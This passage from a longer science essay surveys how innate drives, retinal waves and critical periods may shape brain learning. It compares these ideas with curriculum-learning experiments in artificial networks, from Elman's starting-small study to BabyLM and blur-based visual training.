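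### Steering by choosing experiences

A drive can influence what the cortex learns by changing what an animal experiences, without sending the cortex a teaching signal. If babies look at faces more than at curtains, their visual cortex gets more practice with faces, even if its learning rule is the same for both. Leopold and Averbeck (2022) centre their theory on this idea in *Self-tuition as an essential design feature of the brain*. They compare the hypothalamus to a tutor and the telencephalon (the cortex, striatum and related structures) to a student. The hypothalamus makes a young animal explore, play and seek contact, and the telencephalon learns from what happens. As it learns, the telencephalon takes over more control of behaviour.

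The two parts have extensive connections, although the simplest version of this theory wouldn't require them to communicate directly. The hypothalamus sends fibres to areas linked with the amygdala and hippocampus, and also reaches those systems through the thalamus. It interacts with the dopamine system too, so it could both prompt a behaviour and signal that the behaviour had satisfied a need.

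This theory is less demanding than Byrnes's and explains some of the same facts. It could explain why humans become experts on faces and squirrels on nuts despite having similar cortical circuits. It doesn't explain how the word "spider" comes to cause fear, because a person can hear the word without exploring anything or encountering a spider. Leopold and Averbeck also note that little is known about when particular hypothalamic circuits start to drive behaviour, which matters a lot for a theory about early life.

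### Separate teaching signals in birds and flies

Byrnes's theory requires teaching signals that are more varied than a single reward and that can depend on what the animal has learned. Songbirds show that teaching signals can depend on learning. A young bird memorises an older bird's song, then practises thousands of times. Marblestone explains in Asterisk that dopamine neurons signal whether a note came out closer to the memorised song or further from it. When the bird sings to a potential mate, its brain suppresses these error signals, so the song stays as it is.

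A songbird's genome can't specify the right notes in advance, because they depend on the tutor. It could specify that matching the tutor's song is rewarding, and that this reward applies during practice but not courtship. The brain has to work out the reward by comparing the bird's song with a learned memory, much as a human brain would have to work out whether a friend is pleased. However, that comparison could take place in a specialised song circuit, so this isn't evidence for a general system of thought assessors.

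Fruit flies have more varied signals. Their dopamine neurons come in about 20 kinds, which respond to different combinations of internal state and outside events. Each kind sends signals to its own compartment of the mushroom body, the part of the fly brain that learns associations, so neighbouring compartments can learn from different signals. This resembles a small set of thought assessors, though Byrnes suggests that humans have hundreds or thousands. Marblestone and colleagues suggest that mammals could use the brain's many neuropeptides (small signalling proteins) to keep a similar variety of signals separate.

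An experiment on rats makes it hard to explain all drives with one learned estimate of how good things are. The rats learned to avoid a cue that preceded an unpleasantly salty taste. When the researchers later deprived them of salt for the first time, the rats approached the cue at once, before they could learn that salt was now pleasant. Byrnes explains this with a separate predictor for the taste of salt. The cue still leads to the same prediction, but the steering subsystem now treats salt as valuable. A rat that could plan ahead using a detailed model of the world might behave the same way, so this result doesn't settle where the prediction comes from.

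### What is still missing

Animals certainly learn to anticipate innate reactions. A mouse that hears a tone before each shock soon freezes at the tone. But nobody has shown that a mammal's brain has hundreds of separate predictors, or that they receive abstract concepts as input from the cortex. Marblestone told Patel that the theory is "very speculative" and that it is hard to say what the next experiment should be. A good test would be to find neurons that predict one innate reaction and stop their signals from reaching the hypothalamus. If Byrnes is right, the animal should no longer react to things it has learned to fear, but should still react to a shock or a looming shape.

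Most of the evidence about drive circuits also comes from mice and rats. Humans have a hypothalamus too, and the basic drives are probably similar, but gentle touch can't explain why a person can feel lonely in a crowd or feel better after reading a letter. The effect of touch wasn't universal even among mice, since a second strain also sought more company after isolation but showed no preference for the cloth tunnel.

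Experience changes the steering subsystem as well. *Neural Mechanisms of Social Homeostasis* describes the neural systems behind social behaviour as products of both an individual's history and its genes. The mutant mice that were slow to escape also adapted abnormally to a repeated threat, which shows that even escape from a visual threat normally changes with experience. Marblestone accepts that the steering subsystem has some plasticity, but thinks the cortex has vastly more.

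Experience matters little for the theory if it only adjusts an inherited circuit, but it matters more when researchers use adult animals to work out what is inherited. The mice in Dulac's laboratory had lived with their sisters before the experiment, so their reunion neurons could have come to respond to gentle touch as the mice learned to associate it with company. The match with particular cell types makes an inherited circuit more likely, but a cell type can be inherited even if its response to touch is learned. Recording from the same cell types in mice that had grown up with very little touch would help show whether the response is inherited or learned.

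## Does the timing of brain development set a curriculum?

A drive to look at faces or seek company changes what a young brain learns by changing its experiences. The genome could also change what the brain learns by controlling when each region is plastic, that is, when activity can easily change its connections. A region learns from the signals that reach it while it is plastic, so moving that period earlier or later can change what it learns.

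Suppose that each day a synapse's strength w moves part of the way towards its current input x:

w(t + 1) = w(t) + η(t) (x(t) − w(t))

Two regions with the same learning rule start at w = 0 and receive the same input, which is 0 for 20 days and 1 for the next 20. They differ only in when they learn. The first has η = 0.1 for the first 20 days and 0 afterwards, so it ends at w = 0. The second has η = 0 for the first 20 days and 0.1 for the last 20, so it ends at w = 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88.

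A timetable like this takes up almost no room in the genome. Storing an opening and a closing time for each of 200 cortical areas, at 8 bits per time, would take 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes. But the timetable doesn't contain what the brain learns, so it works only if the right experiences reliably occur at the right age.

If the learning rate η stayed at 0.1 for life, only about 0.5% of a day's influence would be left after 50 days. Early experience can have a lasting effect if plasticity then falls, but this only preserves what the brain has already learned. Early experience can also change how the brain learns from later experience, which a useful curriculum requires. A good order could then produce better learning from the same material.

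### Training data from the retina

Before a mammal can see, waves of spontaneous activity spread across its retina. Neighbouring ganglion cells, which send the eye's signals to the brain, fire together as a wave passes over them, while distant ones fire at different times. Under a Hebbian rule, inputs from neighbouring cells strengthen on the same target neurons as a result, which helps form an ordered map of the retina in the brain.

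The waves could also separate the two eyes' signals if waves in the two eyes usually don't coincide. A neuron in the thalamus that receives slightly more input from the left eye will fire mostly during left-eye waves. Its left-eye inputs then strengthen and, if inputs compete, its right-eye inputs weaken. The genome has to specify how the retina starts and spreads a wave, but the waves can supply much of the map's detail.

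Fish and frogs develop in the open and can use what they see for this. *Rules for Shaping Neural Connections in the Developing Brain* suggests that waves may have evolved to replace this visual input in animals that develop inside a shell or a womb.

Researchers have tested the idea by blocking or altering the waves. In normal mice, fibres from the two eyes separate in the thalamus by eight days after birth. Injecting the eyes with a drug that blocks the waves prevents this, according to *Mouse Mutants for the Nicotinic Acetylcholine Receptor ß2 Subunit*. In mutant mice that lack one part of a receptor needed for early waves, the fibres are still mixed at day eight. They separate by day 14, but in an altered pattern, and the map of the retina is less precise. The mutants also differ from normal mice in the activity of genes that help cells stick together, so changes in the waves may not explain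 all of their abnormal wiring.

Such results leave open whether the pattern of the waves matters or whether developing neurons simply need some activity. Feller (2009), in *Retinal waves are likely to instruct the formation of eye-specific retinogeniculate projections*, argues that the waves instruct the wiring, but adds that researchers have yet to identify which features of the activity do so. *The Wiring of Developing Sensory Circuits* compares several mutant strains and gives a fairly good answer for the map of the retina. The map was accurate in a strain whose neurons fired less than normal but still fired together with their neighbours, and poor in strains whose unusually large waves made distant cells fire together. Restoring a normal firing rate in the original mutants didn't repair their map. So the pattern seems to matter more than the amount of activity.

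The waves may even resemble particular sights. Williams's *Retinal Activity Prepares Blind Newborn Mice for Vision* reports that they start to flow consistently in one direction in the days before a mouse opens its eyes. David Berson, a vision researcher who was not involved in the work, takes this to mean that the visual system can simulate activity that the outside world will later produce. *ReWaRD* reports that artificial networks can also learn useful visual features from simulated waves.

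However, the waves don't train everything, and how they work isn't always clear. *The influence of spontaneous and visual activity* reports that the mutant mice had almost no retinal selectivity for horizontal motion, while mice raised without vision were nearly normal, which suggests that early waves are essential. The waves' directional bias can't explain this difference, because the mutants' later waves had the same bias as those of normal mice. *Development and organization of the retinal orientation selectivity map* found that the retina's map of preferred angles forms without either normal waves or vision.

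### Opening and closing a critical period

In the 1960s, Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel closed one eye of young cats. Neurons in the visual cortex stopped responding to the closed eye, and much of the area that had served it came to respond to the open eye. The same treatment has little effect on adults. In mice, the critical period, when closing an eye has this effect, begins about 20 days after birth, roughly a week after the eyes open, according to *Otx2-PNN Interaction to Regulate Cortical Plasticity*. It peaks around day 28 and ends by day 35 to 40. *Comparative Neuroplasticity in Frontal‐ and Lateral‐Eyed Mammals With Induced‐Binocular Vision Dysfunction* notes that it lasts longer in cats and primates.

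A group of fast-firing inhibitory neurons largely controls when the period opens. The experiments have three main designs:

- **Weakening inhibition.** Researchers deleted the gene for GAD65, an enzyme that makes the inhibitory chemical GABA. Closing one eye then no longer shifted the cortex towards the other eye. Benzodiazepines, drugs that strengthen the effect of GABA, restored the shift, as *Regulation of the E/I-balance by the neural matrisome* describes.
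- **Strengthening inhibition early.** Benzodiazepines can also open the period ahead of time in young animals, according to *Glial regulation of critical period plasticity*. So can extra BDNF, a growth protein that seems to make inhibitory neurons mature faster, as *Mouse vision as a gateway for understanding how experience shapes neural circuits* reports.
- **Removing a brake.** As the inhibitory neurons mature, a mesh of proteins and sugars called a perineuronal net forms around them and restricts further change. Dissolving these nets in adult animals makes the visual cortex plastic again.

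Inhibition makes learning possible. One plausible reason is that without it, almost any input can make a neuron fire, so a Hebbian rule has little basis for strengthening one eye's inputs over the other's.

These experiments are strong evidence that age itself doesn't determine when the cortex can change. A mutation in one gene can postpone the critical period indefinitely, and the adult cortex keeps an ability to change that perineuronal nets suppress. Evolution could therefore adjust the timing with small genetic changes. The experiments don't show whether the normal timing is best for learning, and *Mouse vision as a gateway* calls the benefit of such a narrow window unclear.

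### Sensory areas first

Different brain regions have their critical periods at different ages. *An Extracellular Perspective on CNS Maturation* suggests that higher functions such as language may depend on the well-timed critical periods of lower functions.

Such an order would let higher areas learn from V1 neurons whose responses have already settled. Suppose a neuron in a higher area learns to recognise the letter "l" partly from a V1 neuron that responds to vertical edges. If the V1 neuron later switched to horizontal edges, the higher neuron would respond to the wrong shapes and have to learn again.

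Human brains do broadly mature in this order, from sensory and motor areas to association areas, which combine information from many sources. *Functional connectivity development along the sensorimotor-association axis enhances the cortical hierarchy* analysed brain scans of 3,355 people aged 5 to 23 from four datasets. In all four, connectivity (how closely activity in different areas rises and falls together) increased with age in sensory and motor areas and decreased in association areas. *In vivo whole-cortex marker of excitation-inhibition ratio indexes cortical maturation* cites similar evidence on myelin, the fatty insulation around nerve fibres, which also restricts plasticity. Myelin in the cortex grows fastest during childhood in sensory and motor areas and during adolescence in association areas.

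The evidence is weaker for the start of life. *Precision Functional Mapping of the Individual Human Brain Near Birth* predicted that if sensory areas form first, their layout should vary less between newborns than the layout of association areas. The scans showed no sign of this. The prediction may have been a poor test of which areas form first, or the areas may form in a different order from the one in which they later mature.

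The order of learning also doesn't simply follow the order in which neurons form. According to *Anterior Modifiers in the Emergence of Neurodevelopmental Disorders (AMEND)*, neurons at the front of the cortex develop before those further back, but fibres from the thalamus arrive roughly from back to front, so the gap between developing and receiving this input is longest at the front. That gap could keep frontal areas from specialising too soon, or it could be an accident of how fibres grow. All of this evidence comes from observing normal development, and nobody has made an animal's association areas mature first to see whether the animal learns less.

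### Children who gained sight late

Babies born with dense cataracts in both eyes see no patterns until surgeons remove the clouded lenses. Le Grand, Mondloch and colleagues (2001) tested people who had seen no patterns until they were 2 to 6 months old. More than nine years after treatment, they could tell faces apart normally if the eyes or mouths had different shapes, but were severely impaired if only the spacing between the features differed. They did well on a similar test with geometric patterns, so Le Grand and colleagues suggest that the problem may be specific to faces.

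Surprisingly, missing such early experience matters even though young babies are very poor at this task. *Sleeper effects* (2007) describes several such delayed deficits and proposes that early vision prepares circuits for abilities that emerge much later. Maurer's *Critical periods re-examined* (2017) concludes that deprivation does damage during several periods, and that their timing can't be predicted from normal development. National Geographic's *How we learn to see faces* (2013) reports that some researchers doubt that such a specialised part of face perception has its own critical period.

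At least one inherited bias seems to survive delayed sight. In *Infant face preferences after binocular visual deprivation*, Mondloch, Lewis and colleagues tested seven babies within an hour of their first focused sight. Four were more than 12 weeks old. The babies still had a newborn's preference for face-like patterns, while normally sighted babies of the same age no longer did. The change in this preference apparently depends on visual experience, not just on age.

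Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues (2018), in *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity*, offer a different explanation for the face deficits. A newborn's vision is too blurred to show small details, which may force the cortex to combine information from large parts of an image, as it must to judge the spacing of facial features. A child who gains sight later starts with a more mature retina and sharper vision, and may come to rely on small details. They supported this by showing that artificial networks combined information over larger areas if training began with blurred images.

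Researchers with Project Prakash, an Indian programme that treats children born blind, looked for this effect in 36 people who had surgery at ages from about 5 to 23. They divided the patients into those who saw worse than a newborn before surgery and those who saw at least as well as one, though still extremely poorly. The patients then tried to recognise faces, flowers and bicycles they had just studied.

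Three or more years after surgery, the group with the worst early vision had improved on flowers and bicycles but not on faces. Compared with normally sighted children who wore goggles that blurred their vision to a similar degree, these patients did about as well on the objects but clearly worse on faces. The group that had started with blurred vision improved on both faces and objects.

This is what the blur hypothesis predicts, but the evidence is modest. The difference between the two groups' patterns of improvement was not statistically significant, which may reflect the small samples. A more basic problem is that the second group had seen something during infancy, while the first had seen almost nothing, so an ordinary critical period for faces would predict the same result. Temporarily blurring some newly treated children's vision from their first day of sight would separate the two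 explanations. If sharp first vision causes the deficit, those children should become better at recognising faces than children who see sharply at once, whereas blur shouldn't help if the cause is a missed critical period.

Blur can't fully explain face perception either. Arcaro and colleagues raised monkeys without letting them see faces, and although the monkeys' early vision was otherwise normal, they didn't develop normal face patches.

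Newborns also see little colour, because the cells that detect it are immature. In *Impact of early visual experience on later usage of color cues*, Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues tested ten children who had gained sight late. These children recognised far fewer pictures when the colour was removed, while normally sighted children did equally well either way. According to MIT News' *Study explains why the brain can robustly recognize images, even without color*, the team thinks newborns have to learn to use brightness first and keep this ability once their colour vision improves.

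Wallis and Martin (2025), in *No evidence that late-sighted individuals rely more on color for object recognition*, reanalysed the same data and disagree. Some of the normally sighted children scored close to 100%, which left them almost no room to do better with colour, so Wallis and Martin compared the odds of a correct answer instead of percentages. On that scale, a rise from 95% to 98% is a larger improvement than a rise from 60% to 70%. The difference between the groups disappeared, and the data were 3 to 33 times more likely under a model in which colour helped both groups equally. Wallis and Martin also note in an earlier draft that everyone saw the grey pictures first, so practice could explain some of the improvement. The original study is weak evidence for a curriculum because it had only ten patients and its result depends on the choice of scale.

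### A useful order or a by-product?

Even if the order of development affects learning, evolution may not have selected it for that reason. Jinsi, Henderson and Tarr (2023), in *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning*, ask whether newborns' poor vision is only a by-product of maturation. The retina takes time to grow, and vision is unavoidably blurry until it matures.

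The long human childhood raises the same issue. Human brains take longer to mature than those of other primates, and some genes found only in humans slow the maturation of synapses. A longer plastic period gives association areas more time to learn from language and other people. But a young child's brain also uses a much larger share of the body's energy than an adult's, so slow growth might simply spread the energy demand over more years. Comparing species can't easily separate these explanations, because humans also differ from other primates in brain size, diet and lifespan.

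The order of brain development would seem useful for learning if a mechanism held back a part of the brain that was ready to work, or if changing the order of experiences while keeping the amount similar caused lasting harm. The perineuronal nets that end critical periods are an example of the first kind of evidence, though they may protect what the brain has learned without improving what it learns next. There is little evidence of either kind that starting with blurred vision benefits newborns.

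Ferrets provide some evidence of both. Their eyes normally open 30 to 35 days after birth, although the visual cortex responds to light through the closed lids before then. In *Premature vision drives aberrant development of response properties in primary visual cortex*, Griswold and Van Hooser (2025) opened one or both eyes on day 25, while retinal waves were still occurring. They kept the young ferrets awake in the laboratory for two hours a day over four days. Control animals had the same sessions with their eyes closed. All the ferrets then grew up normally until the researchers recorded from V1 on days 55 to 68, when the critical period was over or nearly over.

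Eight hours of early sight had lasting effects. Neurons normally responded to very slowly drifting stripes at 20% of their maximum, but those driven by a single early-opened eye responded at 35%. Without any stimulus, neurons in control animals fired 2.6 times a second, while those driven by early-opened eyes fired 6.6 times. Preferences for fine or coarse stripes hardly changed, and tuning to angles became slightly sharper. Raising ferrets in the dark has different effects from exposing them to early sight, as it leaves them poor at distinguishing directions of motion but with nearly normal responses to different speeds of flicker.

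Griswold and Van Hooser suggest that closed eyelids protect the cortex until its first circuits are in place. They note that very premature babies often have trouble perceiving motion later, even without known damage to the brain or retina. Early light might contribute, but so might other effects of premature birth. In an older experiment, quail chicks that saw light through opened eggshells lost their visual preference for hens of their own species.

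The ferret results fit the idea that delayed eye opening protects the developing visual system better than the idea that it sets a curriculum. When only one eye opened early, neurons driven by the other eye, which had opened on time, had the highest resting activity, firing 11.1 times a second. Learning the wrong thing from early images doesn't easily explain this, but a general disturbance of excitation and inhibition could. Not every visual system needs such a delay, since tadpoles and zebrafish see patterns from very early stages.

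## Do artificial networks learn better when they start small?

Researchers can train an artificial network several times from the same random weights and change only the training schedule, a comparison they can't make with a single animal. Some schedules put easy examples before hard ones. Others start the network with a limited capacity, such as a short memory, or with poor input, such as blurred pictures, and improve it during training. A genome can't sort a child's experiences by difficulty, but it could easily slow the growth of memory or of the retina. Experiments on capacity and input quality are therefore better evidence about what the genome might specify than experiments on the order of examples.

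### A network that needed a short memory

The best-known argument for starting small comes from the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman, in *Learning and development in neural networks* (1993). He trained a recurrent network to predict the next word in sentences of an artificial language. After each word, the network copied the activity of its 70 hidden units and fed it back in with the next word. This feedback was its only record of earlier words. The language had about two dozen words, and its verbs had to agree with their subjects. In a sentence such as "dogs who Mary feeds bark", the network should predict a plural verb at the end because of "dogs", although "Mary" is closer to the verb.

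The network failed when Elman trained it on the full language from the start, even when he tried other starting weights, architectures and learning settings. It succeeded when he split the training into five phases, each with five passes through 10,000 sentences. The first phase contained only simple sentences, and the share of sentences with relative clauses then rose by 25 percentage points per phase. By the end, the network's predictions were close to the true frequencies of the possible next words, with a cosine similarity of 0.852 (1 is a perfect match).

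Children hear relative clauses from the beginning, so Elman also tried changing the learner instead of the language. He gave a network the full language throughout but wiped its feedback after every three or four words. He lengthened this window in steps to six or seven words, then stopped wiping the feedback. The first phase took 12 passes instead of five, but the network eventually performed just as well. Its short memory at first let it learn only from simple sentences and fragments, so lengthening that memory had the same effect as presenting simple sentences first. A genome could specify such a schedule with a few numbers.

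Elman argues that relative clauses make the basic facts of the grammar harder to detect. The network has to learn to distinguish nouns from verbs and singular from plural before it can learn agreement across several clauses. If it is trained on simple and complex sentences together from the start, it may learn a solution that works fairly often but is wrong.

It may also be unable to leave that solution later. In backpropagation, each change to a hidden unit's incoming weights is proportional to the slope of the unit's response. Elman's units had the response f(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), where a is the unit's total input, and its slope is f(a)(1 − f(a)). The slope is 0.25 at a = 0 and about 0.0066 at a = 5, which is 38 times smaller. Weights usually start near zero and grow, which tends to move a away from zero, so the same error changes the weights less as training continues. Learning itself therefore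 makes this network less plastic, without any separate process of maturation.

Starting small can also go wrong for the same reason. Elman describes a network that should output 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. If researchers at first withhold the case in which both inputs are 1, the network learns to output 1 whenever either input is 1. That rule fits every example it has seen, and the network typically can't unlearn it when they add the missing case.

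### The same experiment with the opposite result

In *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, Rohde and Plaut (1997) used nearly the same network and grammar as Elman but added rules about meaning. For example, any character could walk, but only humans could walk something else, which had to be a dog. In some versions of the language, these rules also linked a relative clause to the noun it described, as they do in English. One version, much like Elman's, had no rules about meaning. Half of the 240 networks trained from the start on text in which 75% of sentences were complex, and the other half started with simple sentences and gradually moved to that text.

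Starting small didn't beat starting with the full language on any version tested. It especially hindered learning on the version most like Elman's, where networks that began with the full language scored 0.992 on the cosine measure against the exact probabilities. Rohde and Plaut then looked for a language on which starting small would help, and found one only when every sentence was complex and the relative clause gave no clue about the main clause, not even whether the main clause's subject was singular. On that language, starting small cut the error from 0.105 to 0.064. Real relative clauses usually contain such clues. For example, someone who hears about a dog that chases cats can already guess something about the verb that follows.

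In *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, Rohde and Plaut (1999) also found that their networks didn't need a limited memory to learn, and that limiting memory became a hindrance as the language became more like English.

The two teams used quite different settings:

| | Elman | Rohde and Plaut |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | −0.001 to 0.001 | −1 to 1 |
| Learning rate | 0.1, then 0.06 | 0.004, then 0.0003 |
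| Momentum (the part of each weight change that carries over to the next) | none | 0.9 |
| Error measure | squared error | divergence, a measure suited to probabilities |

The starting weights probably matter a lot. Backpropagation multiplies the error that reaches a hidden unit by the weights leading out of it. If those weights are a thousand times smaller, the first error signals are too, and the hidden layer barely changes for a long time. This would fit Rohde and Plaut's suspicion, mentioned in *On the effect of curriculum learning with developmental data for grammar acquisition* (2023), that earlier researchers had stopped training on complex sentences too soon.

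When Rohde and Plaut repeated their experiment with settings like Elman's, networks that started with the full language still did better, with a squared error of 0.088, compared with 0.107 for those that started small. Both errors were more than 20 times the 0.0042 they had achieved with their own settings. Poor settings could explain why Elman's network couldn't learn the full language, but it is still unclear why starting small helped. His claim that such a network has to start small looks wrong, since Rohde and Plaut trained very similar networks on the full language from the start. They also found that recurrent networks learn short-range patterns before longer ones, even when nobody orders the sentences by complexity.

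### When the order of examples matters

Researchers in machine learning took up the idea under the name curriculum learning. Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, define a curriculum by how it weights the training examples. Let P(z) be the frequency of example z in the full training material, and let λ run from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end. At stage λ the learner draws its examples with frequency

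Q(z) ∝ W(z) P(z)

where W(z) is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on λ. No example's weight may fall as λ rises, the variety of examples has to increase, and at the end every weight is 1. An infant's improving eyesight doesn't fit this definition, because the blurred images disappear instead of staying in the mix.

One hypothesis is that a curriculum works by smoothing the problem. Gradient descent moves downhill on a landscape of errors and can get stuck in a shallow valley. Starting with easy examples may make the landscape smoother, so that the learner moves towards a deep valley before harder examples add detail.

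In one experiment, Bengio and colleagues trained a network to distinguish rectangles, ellipses and triangles. It did best when it spent the first half of the 256 passes allowed on squares, circles and equilateral triangles. Giving a network both sets of pictures from the start didn't work as well, so the extra pictures alone can't explain the gain. In another experiment, a network learned to rank possible next words in text from Wikipedia. The curriculum began with passages that used only the 5,000 most common words and added 5,000 more on each pass, up to 20,000. The network trained this way was behind one trained ordinarily at first, but overtook it after about a billion updates. The average logarithm of the correct word's rank ended at 2.78 with the curriculum and 2.83 without it, a small but reliable improvement.

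In the most thorough test, *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) trained more than 25,000 networks to classify photographs. They scored each picture's difficulty by how consistently networks that hadn't been trained on it classified it correctly. Then they tried 180 schedules for enlarging the training set, each with the easiest pictures first, the hardest first or a random order. The random order is a control. If it helps as much as easy-to-hard, the benefit comes from starting with fewer pictures rather than from starting with easy ones.

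With ordinary training, none of the schedules helped. Many beat the average ordinary network, but the best of 180 attempts will usually beat an average by luck. Wu and colleagues therefore trained 540 ordinary networks, divided them into 180 groups of three and used the best group for comparison. No schedule did significantly better than that group.

Training on easy pictures before hard ones made no difference with about 50 passes through the data, but it helped with five passes and helped more with one. With a single pass, even starting with a few randomly chosen pictures and gradually adding more beat ordinary training. Easy-to-hard order also helped by a large margin when 20% to 80% of the labels were wrong. At two of these noise levels, though, the best schedules never used the mislabelled pictures, so they helped by excluding bad data rather than by presenting the pictures in a good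 order.

Wu and colleagues also found that networks with similar architectures, when trained on the same pictures in random order, learn them in much the same sequence. This fits what Rohde and Plaut found with sentences. Gradient descent already learns easy examples before hard ones to some extent, and with enough training time an imposed order adds little.

The mathematical analysis in *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) suggests another condition: order helps most when the examples vary in many ways irrelevant to the answer. The learner can identify which features matter from easy examples with little of this variation. The analysis also finds that easy-first and hard-first sometimes both beat a random order, which may be why researchers have recommended each. In this model, hard-first does best only if the other settings are poor.

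A baby's situation partly resembles the conditions under which the order of training helps. Its experiences are noisy and full of irrelevant variation, and they never repeat exactly. But a baby also sees the same faces and rooms for months, so it's hard to say whether its training counts as short.

### Child-sized text

The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, tests this with language. Entrants train models on roughly as many words as a child hears, or fewer. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes one aim as finding out which features of human learning, including possible innate biases, make it so efficient. The main tracks allow 10 million or 100 million words. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) describes rules that allow up to ten passes through them. There is no limit on computing power.

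Many entrants to the BabyLM Challenge have tried curricula, mostly with disappointing results. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which covers more than 30 first-round entries, reports that curricula were largely unsuccessful, with modest gains in some cases. The winners used an improved architecture, LTG-BERT, and outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Many entrants tried curricula again in the 2025 round, but the most effective entries changed the architecture or the training objective.

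One of the 2025 winners did use a kind of staging. Its model, which came top on standard language tasks in the 10-million-word track, learned by filling in hidden words, and the choice of which words to hide changed as training went on. The texts themselves didn't need any special order. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the fourth round, which adds Dutch and Chinese to English. That should help to show whether any gains depend on features peculiar to one language.

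Limiting memory has worked somewhat better than ordering the text. Several good entries to the first round trained on shorter stretches of text. *What is the Best Sequence Length for BABYLM?* (2025) connects this with Elman's second experiment, in which limited memory forces the learner to break language into manageable chunks. However, keeping the stretches short throughout training imposes a fixed limit rather than a growing capacity. Short stretches can also help for a reason unrelated to memory, since cutting the same text into more pieces may allow more updates per pass.

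Other recent studies examine whether the problem is a poor measure of difficulty. Toborek, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Shallow Heuristics*, conclude that people's intuitions about linguistic difficulty can guide a curriculum for training language models. A 2025 conference paper listed by the Montreal AI institute Mila trained Word2Vec, a method that represents each word as a list of numbers, on words in the order people typically learn them. The representations were more stable early in training than with shuffled words, but gains on general tests of word similarity were limited, and word frequency explained much of the advantage. The representations were also better at predicting the ages at which people learn words, even after a correction for the order of training.

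### Infant eyesight for machines

Wu and colleagues explicitly leave out schedules that change the pictures themselves, for example by gradually raising the resolution. Those schedules are the most like a baby's, and they have produced more encouraging results.

Blur changes which features a network can use. Blurring an image with a bell-shaped filter of width s multiplies the contrast of stripes that repeat every p pixels by

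exp(−2π²s²/p²)

With s = 4, stripes that repeat every 8 pixels keep 0.7% of their contrast, while stripes that repeat every 64 pixels keep 93%, so fur and skin texture disappear but the outline of the head remains.

Vogelsang and colleagues found that networks trained first on blurred images combine information over larger areas and perform well over a wider range of resolutions. Jinsi and colleagues found that early blur also helps networks learn visual categories.

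The benefit may not last for every kind of picture. Hojin Jang and Frank Tong reported in 2021 that networks trained on blurred faces and then sharp ones could still recognise blurred faces, but networks trained the same way on objects lost the ability to recognise blurred objects. The object networks' detectors shifted back towards fine detail once the pictures were sharp. This is a problem for the idea that infant blur explains why adults recognise blurred objects so well, at least if the brain stays as changeable as the network.

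Zejin Lu and colleagues went further in 2025 with a method they call a developmental visual diet. They used decades of measurements of human vision to adjust sharpness and sensitivity to contrast and colour together during training, following their development from infancy to adulthood. One of their main tests was for shape bias. Most networks classify a cat's outline filled with elephant skin as an elephant, while people see a cat. Networks trained on the diet relied on shape far more than ordinary networks do. They were also more robust to distorted images and to adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool a network.

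This is the best evidence so far that a human-like schedule can produce human-like vision. It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from the schedule, because blurred and faded pictures also add variety to the training. The right comparison would be a network trained on the same degraded pictures in random order, similar to the random control Wu and colleagues used.

Training can start even earlier, with simulated retinal waves before any pictures. In *ReWaRD*, networks trained on such waves learned features resembling those in V1, and these features helped later training on real images about as much as a leading pretraining method did. The waves require no visual experience, so the benefit here comes as much from having extra training material before birth as from the order of that material.

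### What depends on the kind of staging

| What changes during training | Final accuracy | Speed | Robustness and use of shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of examples | Little or no gain for Wu and colleagues with long training, and little in BabyLM | Better results after one to five passes | Large gains with wrong labels, partly from leaving them out |
| Memory | Essential for Elman, unnecessary or harmful for Rohde and Plaut | Elman's first phase took longer | – |
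| Quality of the input | Gains in some studies of faces and categories | – | Clearest gains, though blur robustness can fade for objects |

Most of the null results concern the order of examples, which is the kind of staging a genome is least able to control. Wu and colleagues had to train other networks on their pictures before they could rank them. Evolution can't rank the particular objects in one child's home that way, although inborn drives can do some of the selecting. A genome needs much less information to control input quality. Three curves, one each for sharpness, contrast and colour, with three 8-bit settings per curve, would take 72 bits, or 9 bytes, beyond what the genome already needs to build the eye.

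Whether early blur appears to help also depends on the test. A network can score well on ordinary, sharp photographs by using texture, so a test on them could miss most of the effect of early blur. If researchers had compared only final accuracy, infant-like vision might have seemed to help almost as little as ordered text.

### A network that never stops learning

A null result in these networks is weak evidence about brains, mainly because the two differ in plasticity. In ordinary training, all the layers can keep changing until near the end, in response to the same final data, so early learning that no longer helps can fade. In a brain, the visual cortex becomes much less plastic while later areas are still learning.

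Suppose a detector starts 2 pixels wide, and each training pass moves it a tenth of the way towards the width that suits the pictures, which is 8 pixels for blurred ones and 2 for sharp ones. After 20 blurred passes, it is about 7.3 pixels wide. If 80 sharp passes follow, it returns to 2.0 pixels, and a researcher who measured it then would conclude that the blur had done nothing. If the detector instead stopped changing after five sharp passes, it would stay at 5.1 pixels. Jang and Tong's object networks may have lacked such a stopping point, though nobody has shown that one preserves human adults' ability to recognise blurred objects.

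A brain also can't get its experience in random order. Wu and colleagues trained their ordinary networks on shuffled samples of the whole dataset from the first step, and went through the dataset many times. A child can't have a shuffled sample of its first twenty years. Its experience will come in some order whatever the genome does, and a bad order could do harm even if the best one is no better than shuffling.

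None of this shows that human development follows a good curriculum. Loss of plasticity preserves mistakes as well as useful habits, as in Elman's network that never recovered from the missing case. A brain may need careful staging only because its regions stop changing, and a learner that stayed plastic might do just as well without it. Researchers could test this by training networks on the same pictures from blurred to sharp, from sharp to blurred and in random order, with and without freezing the layers one after another, starting nearest the input. If blurred-to-sharp training worked best only when the layers froze, the order and the closing of critical periods would have to be inherited together.

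## What do genetic changes found only in humans do to the developing brain?

Researchers can also study the innate specification by looking at how it changed as human brains became different from those of other apes. Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor roughly six million years ago, and the human cortex is now about three times as large as a chimpanzee's. If researchers knew which changes in DNA mattered most for human abilities, they could see whether evolution had mainly altered the brain's architecture, learning rules, drives or timetable. So far they have studied only a few human-specific changes closely. Most of the best understood ones increase the number of neurons in the cortex, but that is also the kind of effect researchers are best able to detect.

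### How to test a human gene in another animal

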